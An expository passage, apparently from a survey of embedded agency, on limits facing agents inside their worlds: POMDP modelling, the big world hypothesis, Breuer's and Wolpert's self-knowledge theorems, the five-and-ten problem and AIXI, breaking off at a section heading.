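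Changes to the learning rule are harder to represent. A modeller can include the exploration rate in the state and make the environment replace 90% of the agent's choices with random ones. The modeller can also include the table of learned values, as a memory that soap erases. But the policy that reads this memory is still outside the state, so soap can't change it. The best policy for this POMDP would avoid the soap from the beginning, because computing that policy requires already knowing what soap does. The larger POMDP therefore describes the damage correctly, but solving it doesn't explain how an agent could discover the danger while its own learning rule is at risk.

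Miles also argues that a POMDP has no natural way to represent facts about how an agent decides. In a well-known puzzle, a driver will rescue a stranded hitchhiker only if the hitchhiker is likely to pay afterwards, and can judge this with 98% accuracy. In an MDPEA, the driver's sensor can examine the hitchhiker's brain, but in a POMDP the hitchhiker's policy is outside the state, so the sensor cannot examine it. A modeller could add a variable for the hitchhiker's intention, but would then have to ensure that it matched what the policy did.

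Miles's model also has fixed boundaries. Each sensor is a single unit, so a scratched camera counts as a new sensor. Nothing in the world can tamper with the channel that carries rewards to the brain. The definition also allows two sensors that each report the other's output, which leaves both outputs undefined. Miles suggests limiting the computing resources of brains and sensors, which would exclude such contradictions and make the agents more like real machines.

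## Agents smaller than the world they act in

A robot's computer is a small part of the world the robot acts in, so its memory is limited whether or not a modeller limits it. An agent can often add memory, but it can't add enough to store the full state of its environment, because the added memory would be part of that environment too.

Conway's Game of Life shows the problem on a small scale. Life is an unlimited grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead. The rule is deterministic and easy to learn.

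### Why a perfect sensor feed would not be enough

Suppose an agent is a block of 100 by 100 binary cells and only has to deal with the surrounding patch of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. The agent has 2^10,000 possible configurations, and the patch has 2^1,000,000. Even if sensors reported every cell in the patch, the agent usually couldn't store one complete reading. It could store a short description of a mostly empty patch, but most patterns have no short description.

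An exact model of the world would also have to include the agent. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a fully detailed model of the agent would be as big as the agent itself, which leaves no room for anything else. They add that an agent smaller than its world might still know the true physics and starting conditions, but be able to work out the consequences only very roughly. In Life, for example, the agent could easily store the rule.

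Applying the rule takes the most computation. A cell's next value depends on the 3 by 3 block around it, and its value k steps ahead depends on a block with sides of 2k + 1 cells. For ten steps, that block is 21 by 21 cells and has about 6 × 10¹³² possible patterns.

| Steps ahead | Cells that matter | Cell updates to calculate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 |
| 2 | 25 | 10 |
| 10 | 441 | 1,330 |
| 100 | 40,401 | 1,333,300 |

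An agent inside Conway's Game of Life would have to calculate the grid's updates with machinery made of cells. Calculating one update would take many cells and many steps, while the grid updates every cell at once.

The sensor readings would also arrive after the event the agent wanted to predict. Changes in Life spread by at most one cell per step, so information from the edge of the 21 by 21 block takes at least ten steps to reach the centre.

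### Learning when no hypothesis is true

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of hypotheses and a prior probability for each. Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is one of these hypotheses and has a prior above zero. An agent much smaller than its world usually can't satisfy this assumption, because every hypothesis it can store and use leaves out part of the environment.

Bayesian learning keeps one guarantee without realizability. Let π(h) be the prior probability of hypothesis h, and h(e) the probability that h gives to the evidence e. The learner's own probability for e is a weighted sum over all hypotheses, so it is at least π(h)h(e). Taking logarithms gives

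−log P(e) ≤ −log h(e) + log(1/π(h))

The left side is the learner's loss, which is large if the learner gave a low probability to what happened. A learner with 1,024 equally likely hypotheses therefore never does more than 10 bits worse than the best of them, however much data it sees and even if all of them are false.

Demski and Garrabrant list what can go wrong if the learner needs more than this:

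- its beliefs may swing back and forth forever;
- its probabilities may not be calibrated, so that events it considers 60% likely don't happen 60% of the time;
- its estimates of averages and other statistics may be arbitrarily bad;
- its estimates of hidden quantities may be bad;
- it may fail to identify what causes what.

Suppose a coin is fair, but the learner considers only two possibilities, that it lands heads 40% or 60% of the time. If both are equally likely at first, the odds in favour of 60% are 1.5ᵈ to 1, where d is the number of heads minus the number of tails. After 10,000 tosses, d is typically about 100 in either direction. At d = 100, the odds in favour of 60% are about 4 × 10¹⁷ to 1, even though that hypothesis is false. But d repeatedly returns to zero, so the learner keeps switching from one false belief to the other. Its total loss still stays within 1 bit of the better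 hypothesis's loss.

Good predictions don't guarantee good actions. AIXI's predictions have bounded loss compared with any computable predictor, but according to Demski and Garrabrant, the existing proofs that it acts well all assume realizability. AIXI can consider every computable world only because it is much bigger than any of them.

Bayes' rule also requires the learner to know what each hypothesis predicts. If an agent knows the rule of Life but can't calculate the next 100 steps, it can't tell how strongly the pattern that appears supports the rule.

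Leonard Savage recognized the problem when he set out the principles of Bayesian decision theory. *Foundations of Statistics* restricts the theory to a "small world". *Making decisions in large worlds* recounts his explanation that people can always look before they leap in a small world, but in a large one they can't cross some bridges until they come to them.

### The big world hypothesis

In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton published a paper on what they call the big world hypothesis, which Amii, an AI institute in Alberta, had summarized in its account of an earlier talk by Javed (Amii, 2023). The hypothesis is that for many problems, the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best policy even with unlimited data. In the 2026 Sequoia Capital interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls this obvious because the world contains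 many other agents.

A large MDP may therefore have a fixed optimal policy that no agent inside it can store. Sutton concludes that an agent should keep adjusting its approximation to suit the part of the world it is in, which researchers call tracking, rather than converge on a single solution. *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes further and argues that the environments worth studying shouldn't allow a fixed optimal policy, since finding one would end the learning.

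*On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) showed that tracking can beat converging even if the world never changes. Suppose an agent wanders at random around a ring of 20 positions. Ten neighbouring positions show a 1, and the other ten show a 0. The agent doesn't know where it is, and it stores a single number as its prediction of what it will see next.

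The best fixed number is 0.5, which gives an average squared error of 0.25. If the agent instead replaces its number with the value it has just seen, it is wrong only when it crosses one of the two borders. That happens on 10% of steps, so the error falls to 0.10. Copying the last value works because neighbouring positions tend to match. If the 1s and 0s had no pattern, copying would give an error of about 0.5, and the agent would do better to keep its number at 0.5.

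Koop (2008) calls this tendency temporal coherence in *Investigating Experience*, and found that in Go, too, a program whose memory adapted to recent experience did much better than the best fixed solution. Sutton and colleagues also tested an algorithm that adjusts its own learning rate, and it made a large long-term difference when tracking but only a small one when converging.

These results depend on what counts as learning. One can describe the agent on the ring as relearning its prediction at every step, or as following the fixed rule "predict the last value" with that value as its agent state. A program that converged on this rule would do just as well, so tracking seems to have an advantage only over converging methods that have too little memory.

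Limited memory can also change which way of learning is best. In *Learning in a Small/Big World*, Leung (2020) models people as automata with a limited number of memory states. When the world is small relative to this memory, the best way to learn is almost Bayesian. In a big world it can be very different. Leung finds that habits such as ignoring correlations or staying overconfident can be optimal there, though they never are in a small world.

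### An agent made of cells

Researchers often create a big world by restricting the agent. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024) judge a learner by its average error under a limit on its capacity. Alex Lewandowski and colleagues (December 2025) object in *The World Is Bigger!* that such limits can be arbitrary and hard to enforce, and that they restrict what a larger agent could gain. In their model, the agent is limited because it is part of the world.

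Lewandowski and colleagues model the world as a "universal-local environment". It is universal because it can carry out any computation, and local because each cell's next value depends on finitely many cells, through a rule that is the same everywhere. Conway's Game of Life has both properties. They use it only to show that such environments exist, and don't suggest programming an agent in it.

The agent is an automaton made of cells. Some cells hold its internal state θ, others its input x, and others its output y. Two functions describe what it does:

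y = π(x; θ)  and  θ′ = u(x; θ)

In reinforcement learning terms, π is the policy, θ the agent's parameters, and u its learning rule. Both π and u come from applying the environment's own rule k times to the agent's cells.

Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent faces a POMDP and acts as a policy with memory if its input cells are exactly the outside cells that can affect its internal state within k steps. In the Game of Life, an agent with an interior of 100 by 100 cells and k = 1 would need the surrounding ring of 404 cells as its input. With k = 10, it would need a frame ten cells wide, or 4,400 cells. If the input cells didn't cover the whole frame, something could enter through the gap and change the agent's memory without counting as an observation.

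The state here is the whole grid, so unlike in an ordinary POMDP, it includes the cells that hold the agent's memory. If a moving pattern hits the agent and scrambles its memory, the pattern counts as an input, and u describes the damage as one more update. But an agent that meets the condition has a well-defined input channel, which Demski and Garrabrant's embedded agents lack. The result therefore covers agents that are small but have a clear border.

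The agent's capacity can't exceed the number of its internal states. An agent with 20 binary internal cells has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states. If its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within that many updates and then repeat, so it can't produce a pattern with a longer period. Each extra cell doubles this limit, but the limit is always finite, while the grid is infinite.

Lewandowski and colleagues mention two further limits. The agent's inputs and outputs can't be arbitrarily small, so it can't sense or affect the finest details of its world. The world may also take several steps for each step the agent takes, in which case the agent misses what happens in between.

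### Interactivity

Lewandowski and colleagues wanted an objective that an agent can pursue only if it keeps learning. They propose "interactivity", which depends on how complex the agent's behaviour is and how well its past predicts it. Let K(b) be the length of the shortest program that outputs a sequence b, and K(b | c) the length of the shortest one that does so when given c. Then

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour | past behaviour)

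An agent that outputs 0 forever scores about zero, because both terms are small. An agent that outputs 1,000 coin flips also scores about zero, because knowing its past doesn't shorten the description of its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from the agent's past.

The paper argues that an agent's maximum interactivity is proportional to its capacity C. Apart from constants, it lies between αC and C, where α is a fraction below 1. The upper limit assumes that the agent generates its own behaviour. But the definition of behaviour includes the agent's inputs, and a complicated environment could supply inputs more complex than the agent. The argument is therefore most convincing for an agent that observes only its own actions.

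Lewandowski and colleagues claim that interactivity measures the capacity for adaptive behaviour, though they describe this claim as speculative. One case against it is an agent that stores a random string of 1,000 bits and outputs it over and over. The next 1,000 bits take about 1,000 bits to describe from scratch but almost none given the past, so the agent scores about 1,000, although it isn't adapting to anything. The paper's proof that an agent must not stop learning doesn't rule out this case, because its definition of learning includes any change of internal state, even keeping track of a position in a string.

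### Linear and nonlinear networks

No program can compute K in general, so the experiments use prediction errors instead. The agent observes only its own actions, and there is no outside environment. Each action is a list of 1,000 numbers, which a policy network computes from the previous action. A linear predictor with a million weights learns to predict the discounted sum of future actions by the TD(0) rule. At each step:

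1. The policy generates a sequence of ten future actions.
2. A frozen copy of the predictor and a copy that keeps learning both make predictions along this sequence.
3. The program adds up each copy's squared errors and subtracts the learning copy's total from the frozen copy's.
4. It adjusts the policy to increase this difference, takes one action and updates the real predictor once.

The policy therefore gets a high score for actions that the predictor can't yet predict but can quickly learn to predict. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies are identical and the score is zero.

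Lewandowski and colleagues compared policy networks of up to four layers. Some used ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and others were purely linear. The deep ReLU network's score collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. The deep linear network kept its score up by producing a slowly changing wave. A fixed linear predictor could follow the wave for a short time, but following it longer required continued learning. Widening the linear network raised its score slightly, while making it deeper raised it a lot.

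A stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can, so the ReLU network could represent a wider range of policies. Its failure therefore probably comes from training. With four layers and ten steps, the training signal passes through the equivalent of 40 layers, and Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting instability could explain part of the gap.

The collapse also resembles loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually loses its ability to learn. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton describes a remedy called continual backprop, which keeps adding new units with random weights during training.

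### How well a simple agent can do

*Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) proves that a small agent can be competent in a world of any complexity. The agent uses a fixed rule to summarize its history as one of S agent states. It learns a value for each of A actions in each agent state, using a form of Q-learning that overestimates actions it has rarely tried, and it plans further ahead as it gains experience.

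An agent's performance depends on how much its agent state, a summary of its history, leaves out. Two histories may lead to the same agent state even though the best achievable return after a given action differs between them. The distortion Δ is the largest such difference. The quantity τ measures how long the average reward takes to settle under the best policy that uses only the agent state. After T steps, the average is within τ/T of its long-run value. The definition of Δ covers all planning horizons longer than τ.

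The agent's long-run average reward per step is at most 4Δ below that of the best possible policy. In some environments, every policy that uses only the agent state falls short by at least Δ, so this guarantee is within a factor of four of the best possible. Some older planning methods can lose about τΔ per step. With τ = 100 and Δ = 0.01, they can lose about 1, which is the entire reward if rewards lie between 0 and 1, while Dong and colleagues' agent loses at most 0.04.

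If the distortion is zero, the total loss over T steps is at most about

(√(SA) + τ) T^(4/5) + SA T^(1/5) + τ⁵

apart from constants and logarithms. The number of states in the environment doesn't appear, so it can be infinite. But the agent may learn slowly. In the long run, the bound on the average loss per step shrinks like T^(−1/5), so halving it takes 32 times as much experience.

In one example, the agent runs a service station with room for one customer at a time. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. Fast service takes one step and costs 50 cents, while slow service is free but has only a 50% chance of finishing at each step. How often customers arrive depends on the longest of the last dozen service times. The best policy is to always use fast service, which earns an average profit of 50 cents per step.

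The agent's state records only whether a customer is present, not the station's reputation. It still learned that its choices affect future arrivals, and its profits rose. Two simpler programs never switched to fast service. One assumed a fixed arrival rate, and the other tested fast service on only a few customers, which does little to shorten the longest of the last dozen service times.

The 4Δ guarantee is informative only if Δ is below 0.25, because rewards lie between 0 and 1 and no agent can lose more than 1 per step. Any two histories that the agent treats alike must then differ in future reward by less than a quarter of the maximum reward for a single step. The service station probably doesn't meet this condition, since a bad reputation that drives away even one customer costs 50 cents. The agent's success there suggests that simple agents can do well in more cases than the theorem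 covers.

### Which tasks favour which side

Dong and colleagues' theorem is compatible with the big world hypothesis. Under the theorem, a simple agent does well if a small, fixed summary has little distortion. The hypothesis implies that for many tasks, any summary within the agent's capacity has too much distortion.

The standard machine maintenance problem seems to favour the fixed summary, since the result of the last inspection and the time since then are enough. Sutton also treats formal mathematics and games like Go as separate cases, because their rules are known and a program can plan with them.

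Whether a world is too big for an agent also depends on the agent's capacity. In 2007, Go was too big for programs to evaluate every position well, so adapting to the current game helped. AlphaZero later reached superhuman strength with a network that stays fixed during play, though it still focuses on the current part of the game by searching ahead from each position.

Sutton's contrasting examples are friction, wear in a robot's motors, and what other people are thinking. Tracking should help most when these change slowly enough for the agent to keep up. Javed mentions people who lose the sense of where their limbs are and can no longer walk. Over two or three years, they can learn to walk again by watching their feet. A fixed policy that relied on the lost sense would keep failing.

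Self-driving cars are harder to classify. The interviewer pointed out that several newer companies train their cars mainly in simulators and that this has worked well. Javed replied that engineers must have compared the simulator with the real world and corrected it many times. If so, these cars can manage without learning much themselves partly because engineers keep track of the world for them.

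## What an agent cannot learn about a world that includes itself

An agent cannot learn some facts about its world however much memory it has. These facts involve the agent itself, since its memory, answers and actions are part of that world. Thomas Breuer proved that no observer can distinguish every state of a world it belongs to, and David Wolpert proved that no device can correctly answer every question about its own answers. Both results limit what is physically possible. A third problem, which affects only certain ways of reasoning, is that an agent that already knows what it will do may be unable to work out what would happen if it did something else.

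### One record for several states

*The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (Breuer, 1995) proves that an observer can't distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or randomly.

Mayburov (2012), in *Irreversibility, Information and Randomness in Quantum Measurements*, restates the argument using the part of the full state that describes the observer. Call this part r(w) when the full state is w. The argument needs two premises:

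- Whatever the observer has registered at a given moment is part of its own physical condition at that moment, so its record depends only on r(w).
- At least two different full states, w and w′, have r(w) = r(w′), because something outside the observer can vary while the observer stays the same.

The observer's record is then the same in w and w′, so the observer can't tell which of them is the actual state.

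Suppose the whole world consists of three bits, and the observer is the first two. The world has eight possible states, but the observer can hold only four different records.

| Observer's record | Full states with this record |
|---|---|
| 00 | 000 and 001 |
| 01 | 010 and 011 |
| 10 | 100 and 101 |
| 11 | 110 and 111 |

If an observer consists of two bits in a three-bit world, it can hold only four different records of the world's eight possible states, so some states must share a record however it uses its bits. This is true even though the observer is twice as big as the rest of its world. Each extra bit outside the observer doubles the average number of states per record, and with 100 outside bits that number is about 10³⁰.

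Counting states isn't enough if the observer has infinitely many of them. A single whole number can encode two others, m and n, as 2ᵐ × 3ⁿ, so an infinite memory could hold a description of something seemingly larger than itself. Breuer's result still applies, because it requires only two full states that differ outside the observer and agree inside it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Breuer's own version maps each set of observer states to the full states compatible with it, and proves that no such map can distinguish every full state.

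### What an observer can still find out

An observer can identify the full state if it can rule out enough alternatives. Suppose the second bit is a sensor that has just copied the outside bit. Only 000, 011, 100 and 111 are then possible, and each has its own record. But the observer can't confirm from its present record that the copying worked, because 001 gives the same record as 000, so it has to assume that the sensor is accurate. A designer who treats sensor readings as the state of an MDP makes this assumption for the agent.

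An agent can also measure itself coarsely. A robot can store its battery level to the nearest per cent in seven bits, even though it lacks the memory for a complete description of itself.

A second observer outside the three-bit world could read all three bits, but it would face the same limit in the larger world that includes its own memory. Two observers who pool their records form one larger observer, so Breuer's argument applies to the pair as long as something outside them can vary.

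In quantum physics, some facts are available only to a second observer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a lamp that lights if an electron's spin is up and stays dark if it is down. If the electron starts in a superposition of up and down, an outside apparatus that measures the lamp and the electron together can in principle detect interference between "up and lit" and "down and dark". Breuer's theorem implies that no apparatus can measure all such correlations between itself and another system. Breuer thought that an apparatus could still determine from inside whether it was part of a superposition or an ordinary random mixture, but Mayburov argues that it can't.

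No observer is outside the universe, so a complete quantum state of the universe would contain information that no observer could obtain. The physicists Louis Crane and Lee Smolin argue that one should instead divide the universe into two parts and describe what one part can observe of the other.

### Exact knowledge that comes too late

An observer can sometimes learn exactly what state another object was in, but only after that state has changed. *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws* (Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves, 2024) shows this with a simple deterministic theory in which every observer is a physical system with a position and a momentum. The observer's position serves as its record, like a pointer on a dial. The observer has direct access to this position but not to its own momentum.

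Every measurement in this theory disturbs the object. Measuring an object's position moves the pointer by an amount equal to that position and reduces the object's momentum by the pointer's momentum. Measuring the object's momentum instead shifts its position by the pointer's momentum.

Suppose an agent has two pointers, both at position 0. The first has a momentum of 3 and the second a momentum of 1, but the agent doesn't know either momentum. It uses the first pointer to measure an object's momentum and then the second to measure the object's position.

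| Time | Object's position | Object's momentum | First pointer | Second pointer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before both measurements | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Between them | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| After both | 8 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

At the end, the pointers read 2 and 8. The agent knows that between the measurements the object had a momentum of 2 and a position of 8. It doesn't know the object's original position, because the first measurement changed it by an unknown amount, and it doesn't know the object's current momentum, because the second measurement changed that.

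If the agent knew its pointers' momenta, it could correct for both disturbances. A third pointer could measure the first one's momentum in advance, but this would shift the first pointer's position by an amount that depends on the third pointer's unknown momentum, so the first pointer's reading would no longer reveal the object's momentum. Adding more pointers would not solve the problem, because each new pointer's momentum would also be unknown.

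Fankhauser and colleagues prove that no measurement in their theory can reveal both the position and the momentum an object had when the measuring began. They point out that classical mechanics has the same limit if agents can read only their own positions. Physicists' usual assumption that classical measurements can be as precise as one likes seems to depend on someone being able to know the state of the measuring instrument. An agent with direct access to its own full state would escape the limit, so the result depends on how agents are built as well as on the laws of motion.

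### A device that cannot predict its own answer

Wolpert's argument needs no assumption about physical laws. It uses complete histories of the universe, each covering all of space and time. These are called "world histories" below to distinguish them from an agent's own history of actions and observations.

*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) defines an inference device as a pair of functions, X and Y, on the set of possible world histories. X(u) is the device's setup in history u, which includes the question it has to answer. Y(u) is its answer, 1 for yes and −1 for no, and each answer occurs in at least one history. Observation, prediction, memory and control all fit this definition. For example, to predict the weather, someone gives a computer a question in the morning and reads its answer later.

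Let Γ(u) be the value of some physical quantity in world history u. The device infers Γ if, for every possible value γ, some setup x guarantees a correct answer to "Is Γ equal to γ?" This means that in every world history u with X(u) = x, the answer Y(u) is 1 if Γ(u) = γ and −1 otherwise.

*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) gives a minimal example with three world histories. In the version below, the quantity is the state of the sky at noon.

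| World history | Question | Answer | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Will it be clear? | Yes | Clear |
| b | Will it be cloudy? | No | Clear |
| c | Will it be clear? | No | Cloudy |

Under Wolpert's definition, the device infers the state of the sky because it always answers both questions correctly. But it may be right about the second question by luck, because the sky is clear in the only world history where that question comes up. Counting lucky answers as inference makes the impossibility results stronger, because they rule out even inference that relies on luck.

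No device can infer its own answer. Suppose Γ = Y. Then one of the questions is "Is the answer to this question no?" The correct answer is yes (1) when Y(u) = −1 and no (−1) when Y(u) = 1, so it always equals −Y(u). To infer Y, the device would need a setup x with Y(u) = −Y(u) in every world history where X(u) = x. This is impossible because Y(u) is always 1 or −1.

Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and position in nature and could therefore foresee the whole future. Wolpert concludes that even a deterministic universe couldn't contain an intellect that reliably predicted everything about it. For at least one question, any answer the intellect gave would be wrong, even if it computed faster, waited until after the event, or received the correct value as part of its input.

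Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no physical system can perfectly predict its own behaviour, according to *Epistemic Horizons and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* (Szangolies, 2018). *Undecidable classical properties of observers* (Aerts, 2018) uses a similar argument to show that an observer has some definite properties that it can't observe perfectly, so it can't perfectly observe its own state. These arguments resemble Kurt Gödel's proof that some mathematical statements are undecidable, but Szangolies cautions that Gödel's theorem applies to formal systems, not physical ones. Wolpert's proof doesn't depend on Gödel's theorem.

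A second device may well be able to infer what the first can't. For example, a camera pointed at a computer's screen can record the computer's answer correctly. But Wolpert argues that no set of devices can infer everything between them, even with a supervisor to choose the right device for each question, because the set and its supervisor together form a device that can't infer its own answer.

The camera could also be part of the same machine. Similarly, a person who has decided to answer "yes" to the question above can still know that the correct answer is "no". Wolpert's theorem therefore implies that, for any one output of a machine, some question cannot be answered correctly through that output. It doesn't rule out the machine having correct information about what it is about to output.

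### Two devices that try to predict each other

Two devices can't both infer each other's answers if their setups are independent. Call the devices (X, Y) and (X′, Y′), and suppose that every setup of the first can occur together with every setup of the second. Wolpert calls such devices distinguishable. If the first device can infer the second's answer, it has a setup x that guarantees Y = Y′. If the second can infer the first's answer, it has a setup x′ that guarantees Y′ = −Y, since it must be able to answer "Is the first device's answer no?" At least one world history contains both x and x′, and there Y = Y′ = −Y, which is impossible.

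Two devices can sometimes infer each other if their setups are not independent. Suppose one switch sets up both devices. When the switch is up, they always give the same answer, and when it is down, they always give opposite answers. Each device can then infer the other, because no world history has one device set up to match while the other is set up to oppose.

In any group of independent devices, at most one can infer all the others. Better sensors therefore can't give every agent in a group full knowledge of what the rest will do. Reflective oracles, which answer some self-referential questions at random, are one proposed way for agents to reason about each other without contradiction.

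### Which distinctions matter for control

An agent inside its world can act well without distinguishing every state, just as the cart can hold a steady speed despite its biased sensor. Suppose the best action in the three-bit world depends only on the outside bit. An observer whose second bit reliably copies the outside bit can then always choose the best action, whatever its first bit is.

The question that Wolpert's device cannot answer correctly also matters little for most control tasks. A task could depend on that question only if it rewarded an agent for an answer that differed from the one the agent gave. No policy could succeed at such a task, even with perfect knowledge of everything else, so the agent loses nothing by being unable to infer its own answer.

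The result about two devices has more practical consequences. Suppose two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins if the choices match while the other wins if they differ. A player who could reliably predict the other would always win. They can't both predict each other reliably, and each does best to choose at random.

To choose well, an agent must be able to compare actions, including the ones it won't take. Knowledge of its own behaviour can interfere with this comparison.

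### Conditioning on an action the agent won't take

Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It has a probability distribution over everything in its world, including its own action. A common way to evaluate an action is to calculate the probability of each outcome given that action:

P(gets $5 | takes $5) = P(takes $5 and gets $5) / P(takes $5)

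If the agent is certain that it will take the $10, then P(takes $5) is 0. The probability that it takes the $5 and gets $5 is also 0, so the probability of getting $5 given that it takes the $5 is 0/0, which is undefined. The agent therefore can't compare the two bills, even though it knows everything about the situation.

An agent might become certain of its action by working out what its own program will do. Standard Bayesian theory assigns a probability of 1 to every logical truth, so an agent that knows its program and its inputs must already know its output. Philosophers call this unrealistic requirement logical omniscience. Wolpert points out that it implies anyone who learns the product of two huge primes must also know the primes. Real agents aren't logically omniscient, but Demski and Garrabrant note that they may still work out their own actions, especially if their programs are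 simple.

An agent can still face this problem even though Breuer's theorem holds. The agent's record may be the same in many full states, but if the agent takes the same action in all of them, it can know what it will do without knowing which state is actual.

The problem doesn't arise in an MDP whose probabilities are known, because the model includes T(s, a, s′) for every action, regardless of the policy. The agent can look up the result of taking the $5 without knowing how likely it is to do so. A similar problem does arise when an agent has to estimate T from experience. The usual estimate divides the number of times action a led from s to s′ by the number of times the agent took a in s, which is 0/0 if the agent has never taken a in s.

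### The five-and-ten problem

The difficulty remains even when an agent doesn't use probabilities. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that chooses by logical proof. It knows its own program and the program that determines its payoff, which pays $5 if the agent takes the $5 and $10 if it takes the $10. The agent spends a long time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent takes the $5 it gets x, and if it takes the $10 it gets y". If it finds a proof with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

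With this design, an agent that searches long enough always takes the $5, even though the $10 is the default choice and taking the $5 requires a proof that it is better.

The reason is Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. People usually assume that any statement with a proof is true, but a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for a particular sentence P only if it can also prove P itself.

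Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". The argument has five steps:

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent will find it if it searches long enough, and since 5 is greater than 0, it will take the $5.
2. It then gets $5, so the first half of P is true. The second half is also true, because in formal logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its condition is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10.
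3. So if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this, because steps 1 and 2 use only the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
5. The agent finds a proof with x greater than y and takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, though it contains no logical error. Because the agent doesn't take the $10, "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0" and "if the agent takes the $10, it gets $10" are both formally true. The agent's mistake is to use such sentences to predict what its actions would cause. It can't discover the mistake by experience because it never takes the $10.

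One could remove the default and let the agent act on the first proof it finds about the two payoffs. If it looks for short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the correct payoffs have a short proof. But if a more complicated program calculates the same payoffs, the correct proof becomes longer, while a spurious proof can stay short because it bypasses the calculation. The agent may then find the spurious proof first.

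Breuer's and Wolpert's theorems apply to any observer or device that fits their definitions, whatever program it runs, but whether an agent fails the five-and-ten problem depends on how its program evaluates the options. A Q-learning agent that had tried both bills would have learned values of 5 and 10 for them, and would take the $10.

### Uncertainty and exploration as remedies

No real agent can be certain of its own action, since its hardware might fail. This small uncertainty prevents the division by zero, but it doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits.

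Suppose the left path gives a working agent a return of 1 and the right path gives it 2, but damaged circuits would reduce its return by 100. The agent would go right only if its circuits were damaged, so its expected return given that it goes right is 2 − 100 = −98. It therefore goes left, although the right path would be better for a working agent. The figure is correct as a conditional expectation, but the agent treats the damage as if going right would cause it.

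Uncertainty doesn't necessarily prevent a spurious proof either. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can make the same mistake when it reasons about that case.

A better remedy is to make the agent try each action occasionally, as Q-learning agents do when they explore. If the agent sometimes takes the $10, it learns that doing so yields $10. But the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, since otherwise it could treat those occasions as a separate case and ignore what it learned from them. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that makes the agent switch to another action whenever it becomes too certain of what it will do. Like the question that defeats Wolpert's device, this rule makes the agent's confident predictions about itself false. That is useful here because it keeps every action's probability above zero.

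Exploration can still teach the wrong lesson if other agents respond to what the agent normally does, because an unpredictable action can then have a different result from the same action taken as part of a settled policy. Suppose someone applies to be a security guard in a world where everyone explores at random. The interviewer judges character very well and wouldn't hire anyone who plans to steal. A single theft by random exploration might go unpunished, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it or might dismiss it as an accident. The applicant would then learn that stealing is profitable. But if the applicant made stealing a policy, the interviewer would notice and refuse to hire them.

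People looking at the five-and-ten problem from outside can see that the agent should take the $10 because they treat the payoff as a function of the agent's choice and imagine replacing one agent with another. Demski and Garrabrant argue that this approach already resolves most of the difficulty, since it separates the agent from the rest of the world. An agent inside the world can't observe such a function directly, because it sees only what happens after the action it actually takes.

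People don't usually get stuck on such choices, even when they know what they will do. Someone certain to take the $10 may think "I'd have to be blind to take the $5", a strange prediction about the alternative that still leads to the right choice. Demski and Garrabrant use the example because no one has yet given a satisfactory general account of how an agent that is part of its world should work out what would happen if it acted differently. They don't expect intelligent machines to have trouble choosing the larger bill.

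## Theories that place the agent inside its environment

AIXI never faces the five-and-ten problem, because it does not treat its own choice as a fact about the world it models. Marcus Hutter introduced this ideal agent in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still calls it the best understood theoretical limit of machine intelligence. Most of the theories below start from AIXI and change one part of it.

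### What AIXI observes

At step k, AIXI chooses its action by the rule

aₖ = arg maxₐₖ Σₒₖᵣₖ … maxₐₘ Σₒₘᵣₘ [rₖ + … + rₘ] w

w = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), over all programs q with U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ

Here a, o and r are actions, observations and rewards, m is the last step, U is a universal computer, and ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits. Each program is a hypothesis about the environment. The weight w of a possible history is the sum of the weights of all programs that would produce its observations and rewards in response to its actions. AIXI averages the total future reward with these weights and picks the action with the highest average, assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step.

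Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen. One is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for pulling the left lever. The other is 12 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for pulling the right lever. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the left lever has an expected reward of 0.8 and the right one 0.2. AIXI pulls the left lever, and if it gets no reward, it drops the shorter program.

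AIXI doesn't need to observe the full state. A program can keep values in its working memory that it never outputs, such as the tiger's position in the tiger problem, and AIXI has to infer them from its history.

AIXI still separates the agent from its environment, because it models the environment as a program that can send the agent any observation but can't change the rule that chooses the agent's actions. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind and matter.

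### Why AIXI cannot model its equal

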